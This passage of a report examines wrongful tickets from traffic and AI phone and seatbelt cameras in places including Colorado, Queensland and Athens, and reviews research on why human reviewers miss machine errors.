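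In Colorado Springs, a software update led to more than 2,000 drivers being charged twice. Blyn (2026) reports in *Over 2,000 Colorado Springs speeders accidentally double-charged due to software update* that the police department said it had discovered the incorrect citations. The drivers may all have been speeding, and a reviewer could have been right to approve each case.

Delray Beach, Florida, switched on school-zone speed cameras on August 10, 2026, and they had recorded nearly 5,000 violations by late September. Officials had to dismiss or refund some of the $100 fines because of a timing malfunction at one elementary school (Solache, 2026, *Delray Beach school zone cameras issue nearly 5,000 speeding tickets*). In Alexandria, Virginia, a programming problem made a school-zone camera issue 115 tickets when it should have been off. The police dismissed them all and refunded drivers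 automatically, according to FOX 5 DC's *Alexandria police to refund, dismiss tickets after speed camera error*.

In Ireland, defects in two fixed cameras invalidated more than 2,700 speeding offenses, and the authorities had to cancel fines and remove drivers' penalty points. The state auditor's report drew public attention to the figure in September 2026 (Cunningham, 2026, *C&AG*).

By September 2026, Philadelphia's parking authority had refunded more than $1.2 million to over 12,000 drivers, about $100 each, because of a problem with the signs on North Broad Street (CBS News' *Philadelphia Parking Authority refunds more than $1 million in speed camera violations*). The cameras may have measured every speed correctly.

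The largest recent batch of wrongful tickets came from Pueblo, Colorado, where the legal description of a highway work zone did not match the cameras' location. The state had to void about 27,000 tickets and refund more than $1.1 million, according to a Chinese-language newspaper report (星島日報, *科羅拉多州普韋布洛文書作業出錯 州政府須退還110萬美元超速罰單*, 2026). The fine in Colorado's work zones is $75 (CDOT, *Location of Speed Enforcement Cameras*), so more than half of the drivers had apparently already paid. Later in November, state officials admitted that a wrong start date for a lower speed limit on Interstate 25 had also led to wrongful tickets (McBride, *Drivers ticketed due to administrative error in I-25 construction zone*, 2026). A roadside officer given the same wrong date could just as easily have issued wrongful tickets.

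Two small Colorado towns made more basic mistakes. Kersey charged drivers $340 although its ordinance capped camera fines at $40. It voided the tickets in January 2026 after the television station 9News exposed the discrepancy. Neighboring Hudson later canceled every ticket from a camera it had started using without a 30-day warning period, according to KOSI 101.

In Fort Collins, the camera vendor, Verra Mobility, discovered in September 2025 that it had misprinted 477 tickets from one camera (Denver7's *Fort Collins is dismissing nearly 500 speed radar camera citations*). The tickets lacked details such as the owner's name. The city dismissed them, but drivers who had already paid had to email the court about a refund (City of Fort Collins' *Public Notice Regarding Speeding Citations Issued September 4-17, 2025*).

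### Checking tickets one by one and counting them

A second reviewer helps when each has an independent chance of noticing an error. If each independently misses a quarter of the wrong tickets, only one in sixteen gets past both. But extra reviewers don't help with a wrong date that isn't on the screen, as with the school calendars in New Orleans.

A camera's daily ticket count contains information that no single ticket does. If a camera averages four tickets a day and violations occur independently, it will issue 15 or more by chance about once in 50,000 days. If an agency with 1,000 such cameras set an alert at 15 tickets, it would get a false alarm roughly every seven weeks, which one employee could easily investigate. Real traffic varies more than independent violations would, so the agency would need a somewhat higher limit. Chicago set up an alert of this kind after its ticket spikes.

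Some counts can be checked without statistics because the right answer is known in advance. A route in its warning period should produce no fines, a school-zone camera should produce none on a Sunday, and each violation should lead to one charge. A daily search for exceptions to these rules could have exposed New York's wrong start date on its first day, and a search for duplicates could have exposed the error in Colorado Springs just as quickly.

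New York has the necessary data. The MTA publishes a dataset with a row for each violation, including those that reviewers rejected, and already compares routes over time. For example, Streetsblog NYC (2026) reported that tickets for blocking bus stops on the Bx36 fell from 4,905 in September 2024 to 754 in November 2025. The MTA attributes such declines to better driving, but a broken camera would also produce a decline, so a change in the total is only a reason to investigate.

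The legally parked cars would have been harder to find in a route total, where they were mixed with real violations, than in counts by block or license plate. According to the MTA, only about 10% of violators on average receive more than one ticket, so a car with a dozen from the same street deserved another check. Hayden AI's *The Platform* advertises a portal where agencies can manage the traffic rules and analyze the combined data. For its speed cameras, by contrast, New York had lacked the contractual right to rejection data by location.

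Reviewers also need a way to report what they notice. According to the student project MHC Datathon, the MTA's data sort events into seven outcomes: tickets issued, four kinds of exempt vehicle, missing information about the driver or vehicle, and "Technical Issue/Other". None is specifically for map errors. If a reviewer rejected a ticket because the car was legally parked, the case would probably end up in the last category, where nobody could distinguish it from a damaged video. MHC Datathon's *Lost in Transit* counts 17,553 events in that category in 2023 and 145,232 in 2025. The program was also expanding, so the rise doesn't prove that the maps were wrong.

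Counting tickets would not have caught every error. In Pueblo, a camera outside the legally defined zone could issue an ordinary number of tickets every day. So could a camera with missing or faulty signs, or one with a fine that was too high from the start. To find these errors, someone has to check the camera against a document or the street before the first ticket goes out.

| Place | What was wrong | Check that could have found it | Who found it |
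|---|---|---|---|
| New York, legal parking | Map of rules | Tickets by block or plate; some photographs | A driver, then television |
| New York, warning period | Start date | Fines that should be zero | Unclear |
| Alameda | Cars near bus stops, cause unclear | Tickets by bus stop | Drivers |
| Colorado Springs | Double charges | Charges per violation | Police department |
| Fort Collins | Details missing in print | Sample of printed tickets | Vendor |
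| Kersey | Fine above the legal cap | Comparison with the ordinance | Television reporters |
| Delray Beach | School-zone timing | Tickets by time of day | Unclear |
| Alexandria | School-zone programming | Tickets by time of day | Unclear |
| Ireland | Faults in two cameras | Equipment tests; perhaps tickets by camera | Unclear |
| Philadelphia | Road signs | Inspection of the street | Unclear |
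| Pueblo | Legal description of the zone | Comparison with the legal order | Unclear |

No one approving tickets is known to have found any of these errors, though it is unclear whether police in Colorado Springs noticed the double charges through routine monitoring or because drivers complained. The list is biased against reviewers, because errors they catch early don't reach the news. If a reviewer notices on the first morning that a school-zone camera has the wrong timetable, the agency corrects it and nobody needs a refund.

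## AI phone and seatbelt cameras in Queensland and Athens

The software for phone and seatbelt cameras has to determine from a picture whether the object in a driver's hand is a phone, or whether a belt crosses a passenger's shoulder, rather than compare a measurement with a limit as a speed camera does. In the Australian state of Queensland and in Athens, human reviewers have rejected most of what the software flagged.

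Queensland has issued fines from AI phone and seatbelt cameras since November 2021. Acusensus supplies the cameras and the AI, and its staff look at the flagged images first. The Department of Transport and Main Roads manages the Acusensus contract, and the Queensland Revenue Office, part of the state treasury, decides who gets a fine.

### From 208 million assessments to 114,000 fines

The figures for 2024 appear in the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025):

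| Who decides | Cases examined | Cases passed on | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 208.4 million | 2.7 million | 98.7% |
| Vendor's staff | 2.7 million | 137,000 | 95% |
| Revenue office | 137,000 | 114,000 fines | 17% |

The first number is a count of assessments, not cars, because the AI can assess the same picture twice, once for a phone and once for a seatbelt. The 114,000 fines include some that the state later withdrew.

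The vendor's staff let through only about one flag in 20. Because offenses are rare and the AI examines an enormous number of pictures, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false flags. If all the flags that the staff rejected were false, the AI wrongly flagged about 2.56 million of some 208 million innocent cases, or 1.2%. *Harnessing AI* (Brown and Raj, 2026) cites studies from other countries in which similar seatbelt detectors were between 91.9% and 98.9% accurate. Even at 98.9%, a detector would make about 2.3 million mistakes in 208.4 million assessments.

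The vendor could set the AI to flag only the clearest cases, which would reduce its staff's work but miss more offenders. The auditors consider the large number of reviews useful because people check more of the AI's decisions while its accuracy improves.

Human review intrudes on privacy, because strangers look at more than two million pictures of people who apparently did nothing wrong. Software crops the images to protect privacy while the vendor's staff review them. But the program has already had an internal case of images being accessed and disclosed without authorization, according to the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2024), written by the consultancy IIS Partners.

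### What each reviewer checks

The camera takes three infrared pictures of each vehicle. One shows the license plate, one shows the driver's head and upper body from a shallow angle, and one shows the driver's lap from a steeper angle. The AI flags possible offenses, and the system deletes the other images. An employee of the vendor then checks the AI's decisions, and the vendor deletes any images in which the employee finds no offense.

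The remaining cases go to the revenue office, where they get two more rounds of human review. The office's software uses the plate number to fill in the registration details, and staff can look up whether someone has a medical exemption from wearing a seatbelt. A separate check compares the location recorded for the image to the camera's scheduled location. This can catch a wrong location that nobody would notice in a picture of a car's interior.

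Queensland's law makes the phone cases simpler to judge. A driver may not hold a phone or let it rest on any part of the body, even if it is switched off, so a reviewer only has to check that the object is a phone and where it is.

No review times have been published for either stage. If the vendor's staff spent ten seconds on each of the 2.7 million flags, the work would take 7,500 hours, or about four full-time jobs. At 30 seconds each, it would take about 11 full-time jobs. The revenue office handles far fewer cases. The consultants said its staff accessed hundreds of incidents a week, and even 900 in a 36-hour week would leave more than two minutes for each. This estimate is rough because some of those staff answer drivers' letters instead of reviewing pictures, but it suggests that review is much less hurried than in Baltimore or New Orleans.

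The transport department also audits the AI every week by comparing its results with human assessments, and one of the department's advisers regularly audits the vendor's screening. The weekly audits help to improve the AI but are less useful for finding human mistakes, because they treat the human assessments as correct. In 2022 the consultants recommended analyzing the accuracy of the revenue office's second-round reviewers over time, but two years later nobody had done so.

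### Belts that are hard to see

Nearly three quarters of Queensland's seatbelt fines are for wearing a belt incorrectly, for example under the arm. In 2022–23, 63% of seatbelt fines concerned a passenger. These cases are harder to judge than a driver with no belt, and Brown and Raj argue that the pictures are often too poor to decide them.

Infrared light lets the camera take sharp pictures at night, but sunlight can add to it and turn part of the image white, which may hide a belt, especially on the passenger's side. Dark objects can look bright in infrared, so a belt may also blend into clothing made of a similar material. Hair, a scarf or a hand can cover it. Queensland's cameras work all day, but Turkish researchers testing a comparable system left out pictures taken between noon and 3 p.m. because of reflections.

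The two sides disagree about what reviewers do with such pictures. Brown and Raj write that if reviewers can't see the belt crossing the shoulder, they treat it as being under the arm and the driver gets a fine. In correspondence quoted in the Queensland Council for Civil Liberties' *Letter to Department of Transport concerning camera detected seatbelt offences*, the transport department wrote that nobody gets a fine if glare, reflection or weather prevents the reviewer from clearly seeing an offense.

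The state has not published the rules its reviewers apply, so outsiders can't settle this. Brown and Raj point to hundreds of very poor images that drivers have posted online, and the council has seen some too. Drivers with a clear picture of their own offense have little reason to post it, so these images can't show how common the problem is, but they suggest that reviewers have approved some pictures that other people find unreadable.

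Reviewers also lack information that a police officer at the roadside would have had. In Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025), committee chair James Lister described constituents who kept a doctor's letter in the car explaining why they could not wear a seatbelt. One had shown such a letter to police officers for 38 years. After the cameras arrived, the letter was no longer enough, and drivers had to apply for an exemption on a new form. A reviewer who found no exemption on record would have approved the fine.

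### Few figures on errors and appeals

In February 2025, Berkman, a member of parliament, asked the transport minister for the system's false positive and false negative rates, and for the share of fines that drivers successfully contested. The minister gave none of these figures and referred Berkman to the treasurer (Queensland Parliament, *Question on Notice No. 81*, 2025). Berkman put the questions to the treasurer in April (Queensland Parliament, *Question on Notice*, 2025).

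Some accuracy data must exist, because the department told the civil liberties council that it had tested the cameras for several months and examined thousands of images, including some with glare. It declined to release the vendor's commercially sensitive information. Protecting trade secrets is an easier reason to understand for withholding the AI's design than for withholding the number of wrong fines.

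Court cases reveal little, although the penalties are much heavier than in New York or Maryland. A seatbelt offence in Queensland carries a fine of A$1,251 and four demerit points. Drivers who contest it usually have to appear in court twice. The law presumes that the camera was working correctly, and if a driver disputes this, the prosecution can bring in engineers from Acusensus in Melbourne. A driver who loses may have to pay for this, which can cost A$8,000 to A$12,000, or six to ten times the fine. The department told the council that only the camera's supplier could be considered an expert on its own device.

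Some cases end before a magistrate examines the evidence. *Queensland's seatbelt fines deserve a Robodebt warning*, an opinion article in Pearls and Irritations, describes prosecutors dropping cases at the last minute, which left drivers unable to claim their costs.

A driver can win in court even when the reviewer made no mistake. McArthur (2026), in *Man wins seatbelt fine court battle as AI traffic cameras face scrutiny*, reports that a magistrate dismissed Hugo Burton's fine over a passenger who had slipped the belt under one arm during the trip. The picture may have been accurate, but the dispute was over whether the driver should pay for what the passenger did, which a reviewer could not have learned from the image.

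### Double penalties for adult passengers

In September 2023, Queensland disclosed that the system had given 1,842 people too many demerit points over the previous 22 months. State law doubles the points when a driver commits a second seatbelt offense within a year. If the offense is failing to make sure a passenger wears a belt, the points double only when the passenger is under 16.

Before the cameras, police officers enforced this rule at the roadside and could find out the passenger's age. The camera system doubled the points without doing so. As a result, 505 people had already served suspensions they should not have received and another 121 were still serving them, according to the Queensland Government's *Urgent review commissioned into Camera Detected Offence Program* (2023). Barton's *Camera glitch leaves drivers incorrectly suspended* reports the same total of 626 wrongly suspended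 licenses. It also says almost 2,000 people were "incorrectly fined", but the government said the fines themselves were correct.

More careful image review would not have prevented this error. A reviewer could correctly conclude that a passenger was not wearing a seatbelt, and the system would still add the wrong number of points. The transport department found the fault when it analyzed the offenses the system had issued. Bailey (2023), the transport minister, told parliament about it the following week.

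The department could have found the error much earlier with a simple count. Since the correction, only a police officer at the roadside can trigger the double penalty for a passenger, so cameras should produce none of these penalties. A computer can check that every day.

### What the state auditor found inadequate

The Queensland Audit Office recognized the layers of human review as a safeguard. It still concluded that the transport department was "not effectively identifying and managing aspects of ethical risks" in the camera program and in QChat, a chatbot for government employees.

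Its main reason was that the department had not carried out a full ethical risk assessment of either system, which a state policy had required since September 2024. Such an assessment covers what the AI does, what information it uses, whom it might treat unfairly and how people can challenge the result. The department had mostly assessed privacy. It also had no complete list of the AI systems it used, and had not checked whether its management of the cameras met the international standard that the policy prescribes.

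This matters because reviewers can't find some problems by looking at one picture at a time. For example, Brown and Raj suspect that the system may wrongly flag pregnant women, short people and others on whom a belt lies at an unusual angle. A reviewer who sees one pregnant passenger can't tell whether the AI flags such passengers too often. That requires comparing error rates across many cases.

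The department's director-general, Sally Stannard, accepted the recommendations. She replied that both systems had started before the policy existed, which explains why neither was assessed at the start, though the policy had been in force for a year by the time of the audit. She also said the auditors had recognized the controls already in place. The department promised to assess both systems by the end of 2025.

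The auditors did not set out to measure how many fines were wrong, so neither their finding nor their praise for human review shows how well the reviewers did their job.

### Athens: 3%, 7% or 24%

Leaked figures from a pilot in Athens in 2026 describe a program that was struggling to review its flags at all. The cameras had produced about 13,000 flags, and reviewers had dealt with about 5,500 of them:

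| Outcome | Flags |
|---|---|
| Upheld | 400 |
| Dropped because the law did not cover average-speed measurement | 3,800 |
| Dropped as false detections | 1,300 |
| Not yet reviewed | 7,500 |

Headlines gave the share of valid flags as 3% or 7%. The 3% figure is the 400 upheld cases out of all 13,000 flags, which counts every flag in the backlog as wrong. The 7% figure is the same 400 cases out of the 5,500 reviewed flags, most of which failed for a legal reason.

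An average-speed system times a car between two points and divides the distance by the time. The cameras may have measured those 3,800 speeds correctly, but the authorities had no legal basis for fining the drivers. Reviewers judged the other 1,700 flags on the evidence and upheld 400, or about 24%. The AI was therefore wrong about three times out of four on these flags, but it was right far more often than the headlines suggested.

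The 3,800 cases also wasted reviewers' time. Once officials knew that the law did not cover average speed, software could have removed those flags from the queue. Reviewers in Athens did at least drop them. In Canberra, a legal instrument authorizing the cameras omitted the word "seatbelt", and about 6,500 drivers had paid fines before the mistake became public, according to WhichCar. The authorities there treat paid fines as settled, although drivers can ask to have them withdrawn. Police prosecutors in Western Australia have withdrawn some contested fines, and critics of the state government asked in *AI Camera Fines Dropped* (2026) why drivers who had paid should be worse off.

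The official count for Athens lists 2,453 confirmed fines, 420 objections and 52 accepted objections. The number of fines is more than six times the 400 upheld flags in the leak, so the two sets of figures can't describe the same cases at the same moment. The official count may be later, or it may include other cameras, other kinds of offense or cases from the backlog. For the backlog to account for the whole difference, reviewers would have had to uphold about 27% of its 7,500 flags, which is plausible if few of them involved average speed.

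The official figures give some idea of how many errors the reviewers missed. Drivers objected to 17% of the fines, compared with about 3% in New York, and 52 of the objections (12%) succeeded. The error rate was about 2% if those 52 fines were the only wrong ones, and 12% if drivers who didn't object had equally good cases. Pending objections could raise both figures.

Some drivers received fines for gestures such as scratching an ear. The AI's mistake is understandable because a hand held to the ear looks like a phone call, and in a still picture the hand may hide whatever it is holding. But a human reviewer was supposed to notice that no phone was visible. The agency could tell reviewers to reject any case where they can't see part of a phone, though some drivers who were making calls would then escape a fine. Alternatively, a few seconds of video might show that the driver was scratching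 and the hand was empty.

### What so many rejections show

The reviewers in Queensland and Athens did not approve everything the AI flagged, but the share of wrong flags they caught is unknown. When most flags are wrong, even reviewers who catch a very high share of the errors can leave many wrong fines.

If everything Queensland's reviewers rejected in 2024 was wrong, and 5% of the 114,000 fines (5,700) were also wrong, the vendor's staff and the revenue office would together have stopped about 2,586,000 of 2,591,700 wrong flags, a catch rate of 99.8%. Even so, one fine in 20 would have gone to someone who had done nothing wrong. Most of the wrong flags would have been easy to reject, such as those showing an obviously empty hand. The revenue office, which received the harder cases, would have stopped 23,000 wrong ones and missed 5,700, a catch rate of only 80%.

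The revenue office's decisions are therefore the most worth testing. The office keeps both the images it accepts and those it rejects, so an auditor could recheck a sample of each. The consultants advised it to delete images it no longer needs, to protect privacy. It could follow that advice and still allow rechecking by drawing a random sample before each deletion. Images that the vendor rejects are deleted much sooner, so an auditor would have to sample them quickly.

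Whether the vendor is paid per fine would matter most in doubtful cases. It is unclear how Acusensus earns its fee in Queensland, or what the Athens vendor receives. Queensland's contract sets accuracy targets, which officials review every quarter, but these don't rule out a fee per fine.

The 95% rejection rate doesn't settle the question. Even a vendor paid per fine would reject a picture of an empty hand, because the revenue office would reject it too and the vendor would earn nothing. The vendor could gain only by forwarding unclear cases that the office might approve, such as a belt hidden by glare. The state gains from every fine whatever the contract says, and the office that approves the fines also collects them.

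Frequent false flags might keep reviewers alert, since someone who has just rejected 19 pictures has no reason to assume that the AI is right about the 20th. They might also wear reviewers down until they glance at each picture and reject it out of habit, in which case they are more likely to let a real offender go than to penalize an innocent driver. Experiments on rare and frequent errors support the general point that people tend to overlook what they rarely see.

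By this reasoning, Queensland's two groups of reviewers face opposite risks. The vendor's staff see about 19 false flags for every case they forward, so they would tend to reject. The revenue office approves 83% of the cases it receives, so its staff get used to finding cases sound. Its second-round reviewers may expect sound cases even more if they mostly see ones a colleague has already accepted. A wrong fine has to get past all these reviewers, and it is most likely to do so at the last stage, where errors are rarest and hardest to see.

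## Why people miss errors when they check machines

An auditor of a camera program has to find the wrong tickets before measuring the reviewers' catch rate. Researchers running an experiment plant the errors themselves, so they can count how many of the errors people miss. Their subjects are mostly students, paid volunteers and medical staff, not officers approving tickets, which limits how far the results apply to cameras.

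### Rare errors are easier to miss

In 2005 the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for targets in a simulation of airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports these figures and lists several replications.

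For someone reviewing tickets, the target is an error. If the same miss rates applied to a queue of 100,000 candidate violations, the results would be:

| Share of items wrong | Errors missed | Wrong tickets issued |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 3,500 |
| 10% | 16% | 1,600 |
| 1% | 30% | 300 |

A more accurate machine still leads to fewer wrong tickets. But when errors fall from 10% of the queue to 1%, wrong tickets fall by 81% instead of 90%, because reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer.

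People might miss rare targets because they see them less well or because they want more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people shifted strongly toward answering "absent", but their ability to tell targets from other things did not change consistently. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the published average may be too high.

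The best evidence from a real workplace comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the cases they read had cancer, and they missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in normal work. The radiologists also knew that the second session was a test, but one would expect them to take more care with real patients.

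Matching faces is closer to a ticket reviewer's task of comparing a car with its registration record. In an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger, people missed about 25% of mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when only a tenth were, as Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) report in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*.

A particular kind of error can also be much rarer than errors overall. In Mitroff and Biggs's study of a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items, players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Chicago's two tickets with a recorded yellow light of 0.05 seconds were rare errors of this kind, and a reviewer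 could work for years without seeing another.

### Accepting a wrong answer from a machine

In most of these experiments, people searched without a machine's help. A ticket reviewer starts from a machine's conclusion, and so may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept such a conclusion without weighing other evidence.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first did this alone, then again two weeks later with estimates from a working AI system. Without time pressure, seeing the AI's estimates reduced their average error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7.

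The results were less favorable when experts judged whether tumor cells made up at least 25% of the tissue, the level that one kind of genetic test requires. In 38 of the 560 aided judgments (7%), an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. In another 29, an expert corrected a wrong answer after seeing correct advice. The 7% is a share of all aided judgments, including those where the AI was right, so the risk when the AI was wrong must have been higher. But nobody repeated the task without the AI, and some experts might have changed their answers after two weeks anyway.

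*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography experiment, also compared people's accuracy before and after they saw an AI's findings. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, it fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong.

Dratsch and colleagues, whose work *Augmentation or erosion* reviews, report much worse figures. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The gap overstates the harm from wrong suggestions because it compares them with correct suggestions, which may have raised accuracy, rather than with no suggestions. The first ten suggestions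 were also all correct, to build trust.

How easily people notice a machine's mistake depends on the kind of mistake. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. Participants corrected 82% of misread digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They corrected only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for which figures counted, although the rules were on every screen.

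Beck and colleagues also found that people with a favorable view of AI missed more errors. Yet in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people who trusted automation gained more from a face-matching system. Suspicion helped in Beck and colleagues' study because four of the seven answers used to score participants were wrong. The face-matching system was mostly right, and suspicious users rejected some of its correct answers. An agency therefore needs to know how often its machine is wrong before it can rely on hiring skeptics to solve the problem.

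### Time pressure and tired reviewers

Half of the pathologists' judgments had a ten-second countdown. Wrong advice overturned correct answers as often with the countdown (in 19 of 280 judgments) as without it, but the experts' estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without it. This difference is only suggestive because there were so few cases, but there is firmer evidence that the experts relied more on the AI when they were in a hurry. In a statistical model that treats the final estimate as a mixture of the AI's figure and the expert's own earlier one, the weight on the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under the countdown.

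Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Each person first decided alone whether the faces matched, then saw the answer of a simulated system that was right 92.3% of the time, and decided again. At every viewing time, the system's answers raised overall accuracy but lowered it on the pairs the system got wrong. The overall gain was largest at two seconds. Unlike ticket reviewers, people who doubted the system could not look again, because the faces had disappeared before its answer appeared. An earlier version of the experiment, with an easier test, produced no statistically significant effect.

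Reviewers who have plenty of time may still not use it to check carefully. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people spent about as long on wrong answers as on right ones, and those who took longer overall were at best slightly more accurate. Forcing people to wait before they answer has also not eliminated their tendency to miss targets more often when those targets are rare. New Orleans officers decided most tickets within ten seconds, but keeping each ticket on the screen for a minute would not make them study it.

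Attention may matter as much as time. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. Baltimore's officers reviewed tickets on overtime, when their minds were presumably more likely to wander.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Airports in many countries test screeners with software that projects a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results are too low have to take more training.

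*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In one experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a real target in 10% of 250 displays. Adding 50 displays with planted targets and feedback helped the students find more of the real targets, with almost no increase in false alarms. In a later experiment with 32 people, the share of real targets found rose from 68% to about 76%.

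The benefit did not extend to other kinds of target. When people had to look for either of two letters and every planted target was the same letter, they got no better at finding the other. Planting only stationary cars might therefore not help reviewers catch mismatched registrations. To match the experiment, Baltimore would also have had to plant about 500 errors a day, which would have added more than an hour of work even at its officers' hurried pace. Far fewer would be enough to measure the catch rate without trying to raise it.

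Other studies are less encouraging. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, and only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The bursts also increased false alarms. In a simulation of breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

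Judging before seeing the machine's answer does not fully protect people from automation bias. Participants in the face-matching and radiography experiments judged first, and wrong advice still lowered their accuracy. The first judgment is more useful if the program keeps it and sends disagreements to someone else. Washington already compared two separate readings of each license plate. A speed-camera program could similarly hide the radar reading, ask the reviewer to mark the car's position in both photographs, and let software calculate the speed.

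Judging a case before seeing the machine's recommendation takes longer. In a study described in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), people under time pressure who saw a recommendation first answered faster and about as accurately as those who judged first. An agency could save time by sending people only the cases in which the machine is uncertain, an approach that *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* suggests for face matching. That might suit cameras that detect drivers using phones, but it would miss errors like the one in Baltimore, where radar recorded a speed for a stationary car without flagging any uncertainty.

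The evidence on whether a second reviewer helps is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which adding a second searcher reduced the tendency to miss rare targets and another in which it didn't. In the latter study, the two people worked together, so they were not independent.

A person and a machine may also make the same mistakes. Mueller and colleagues cite Carragher and Hancock's finding that people tend to struggle with the same pairs of faces as an algorithm does. Cameras that detect phone use probably have the same problem, because a gesture that fools the AI can fool the reviewer too. Human review has a better chance of catching a false radar reading, because that error doesn't depend on how clear the photograph is.

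Paying for accuracy has had little effect unless the payment favors rare targets. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful difference. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets faster and more accurately than equal rewards did, although rarity still had more influence than reward. Paying reviewers for every rejection would lead to too many rejections, so an agency could instead pay them for catching planted errors and deduct money for rejecting planted correct cases.

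People may miss more errors when rejecting a machine's answer takes more work than approving it. Beck and colleagues required some participants to enter the right figure whenever they marked an answer as wrong. These participants marked fewer answers as wrong than the others did, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct answers. An agency could make rejection easier or, if it wants a reason for every rejection, as New Orleans did, make approval take similar effort, for instance by having the officer confirm each item separately.

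### From the laboratory to the ticket queue

The rare-target effect probably applies to police officers who review tickets, since it appears among radiologists and airport screeners as well as students. It may be weaker for officers than in many experiments, because few drivers object and so officers seldom learn whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people were told after every answer whether they were right, presumably because they kept hearing that there had been no target.

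Officers might resist automation bias better than the general public. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point a target-identification task with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets were less likely to over-rely on the algorithm than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. But the cadets had been trained in using AI, and a 12-minute survey about a hypothetical military target is very different from checking license plates all day.

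A wrong $40 ticket does far less damage than a missed cancer, so ticket reviewers may take less care than radiologists. Reminding them of the stakes might not help. When more depended on the answer, people in *Raising the Stakes* (2025) took longer but tended to defer more to wrong advice from an AI.

Hurry and poor training, perhaps together with trust in the vendor's screening, are more likely causes of Baltimore's failure than the rarity of errors. Suppose that 10% of the tickets reaching the police were wrong and officers missed 16% of those, as the laboratory searchers did in 2005. Fewer than 2% of the tickets sent to drivers would then have been wrong, but URS found that 10.6% were. Either errors were common among the tickets officers reviewed, or officers missed a much larger share of errors than the searchers did.

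The effect cannot explain the high rejection rates in Athens, because errors there were common. It fits the last stage of review in Queensland better, where most cases are sound.

The experiments also don't explain why reviewers missed the errors involving New Orleans's school calendars and New York's wrong start date, because reviewers apparently could not see that information. But they suggest that adding it to the screen would only partly solve the problem. When Beck and colleagues gave people the rules, most still missed the errors that depended on those rules. Software that blocks a ticket when the school is closed doesn't rely on a reviewer to notice the closure.

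### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Green argues that people mostly lack the ability to provide this oversight, and that the policies also cause harm by legitimizing faulty systems. An agency can justify adopting a doubtful algorithm on the grounds that a person will check it, and when the algorithm fails, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

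Evidence from traffic cameras offers some support for this. Florida's courts upheld ticket programs because an officer made the final decision, but the courts did not know how many errors officers caught. New York's transit agency still tells drivers that a city employee reviews every violation, even though reviewers have approved tickets for legally parked cars.

The strongest reply is that review often improves results, even when it is far from perfect. In Queensland, people rejected nearly all of the AI's flags, and nobody would want the state to issue fines based on those flags. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants were right on about 67% of the seven scored screens, while someone who accepted every answer would have been right on three, or 43%.

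Green's position is stronger when the machine is accurate. People helped by the 92.3% accurate face-matching system did worse on average than the system would have done alone, because they also overturned correct answers. In the notation used earlier, with p for the share of items that are wrong, c for the catch rate and f for the share of correct items that reviewers reject, review reduces the total number of mistakes only if

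p · c > (1 − p) · f.

If 7.7% of the answers are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those, review does more harm than good once they reject more than 5% of the correct answers.

That calculation treats both mistakes as equally bad, which makes more sense for a test score than for fines. If fining an innocent driver is twice as bad as letting a speeding one go, the limit doubles to 10%. An agency can therefore have good reason to keep human review even if it lowers overall accuracy, but it should admit that some offenders will escape.

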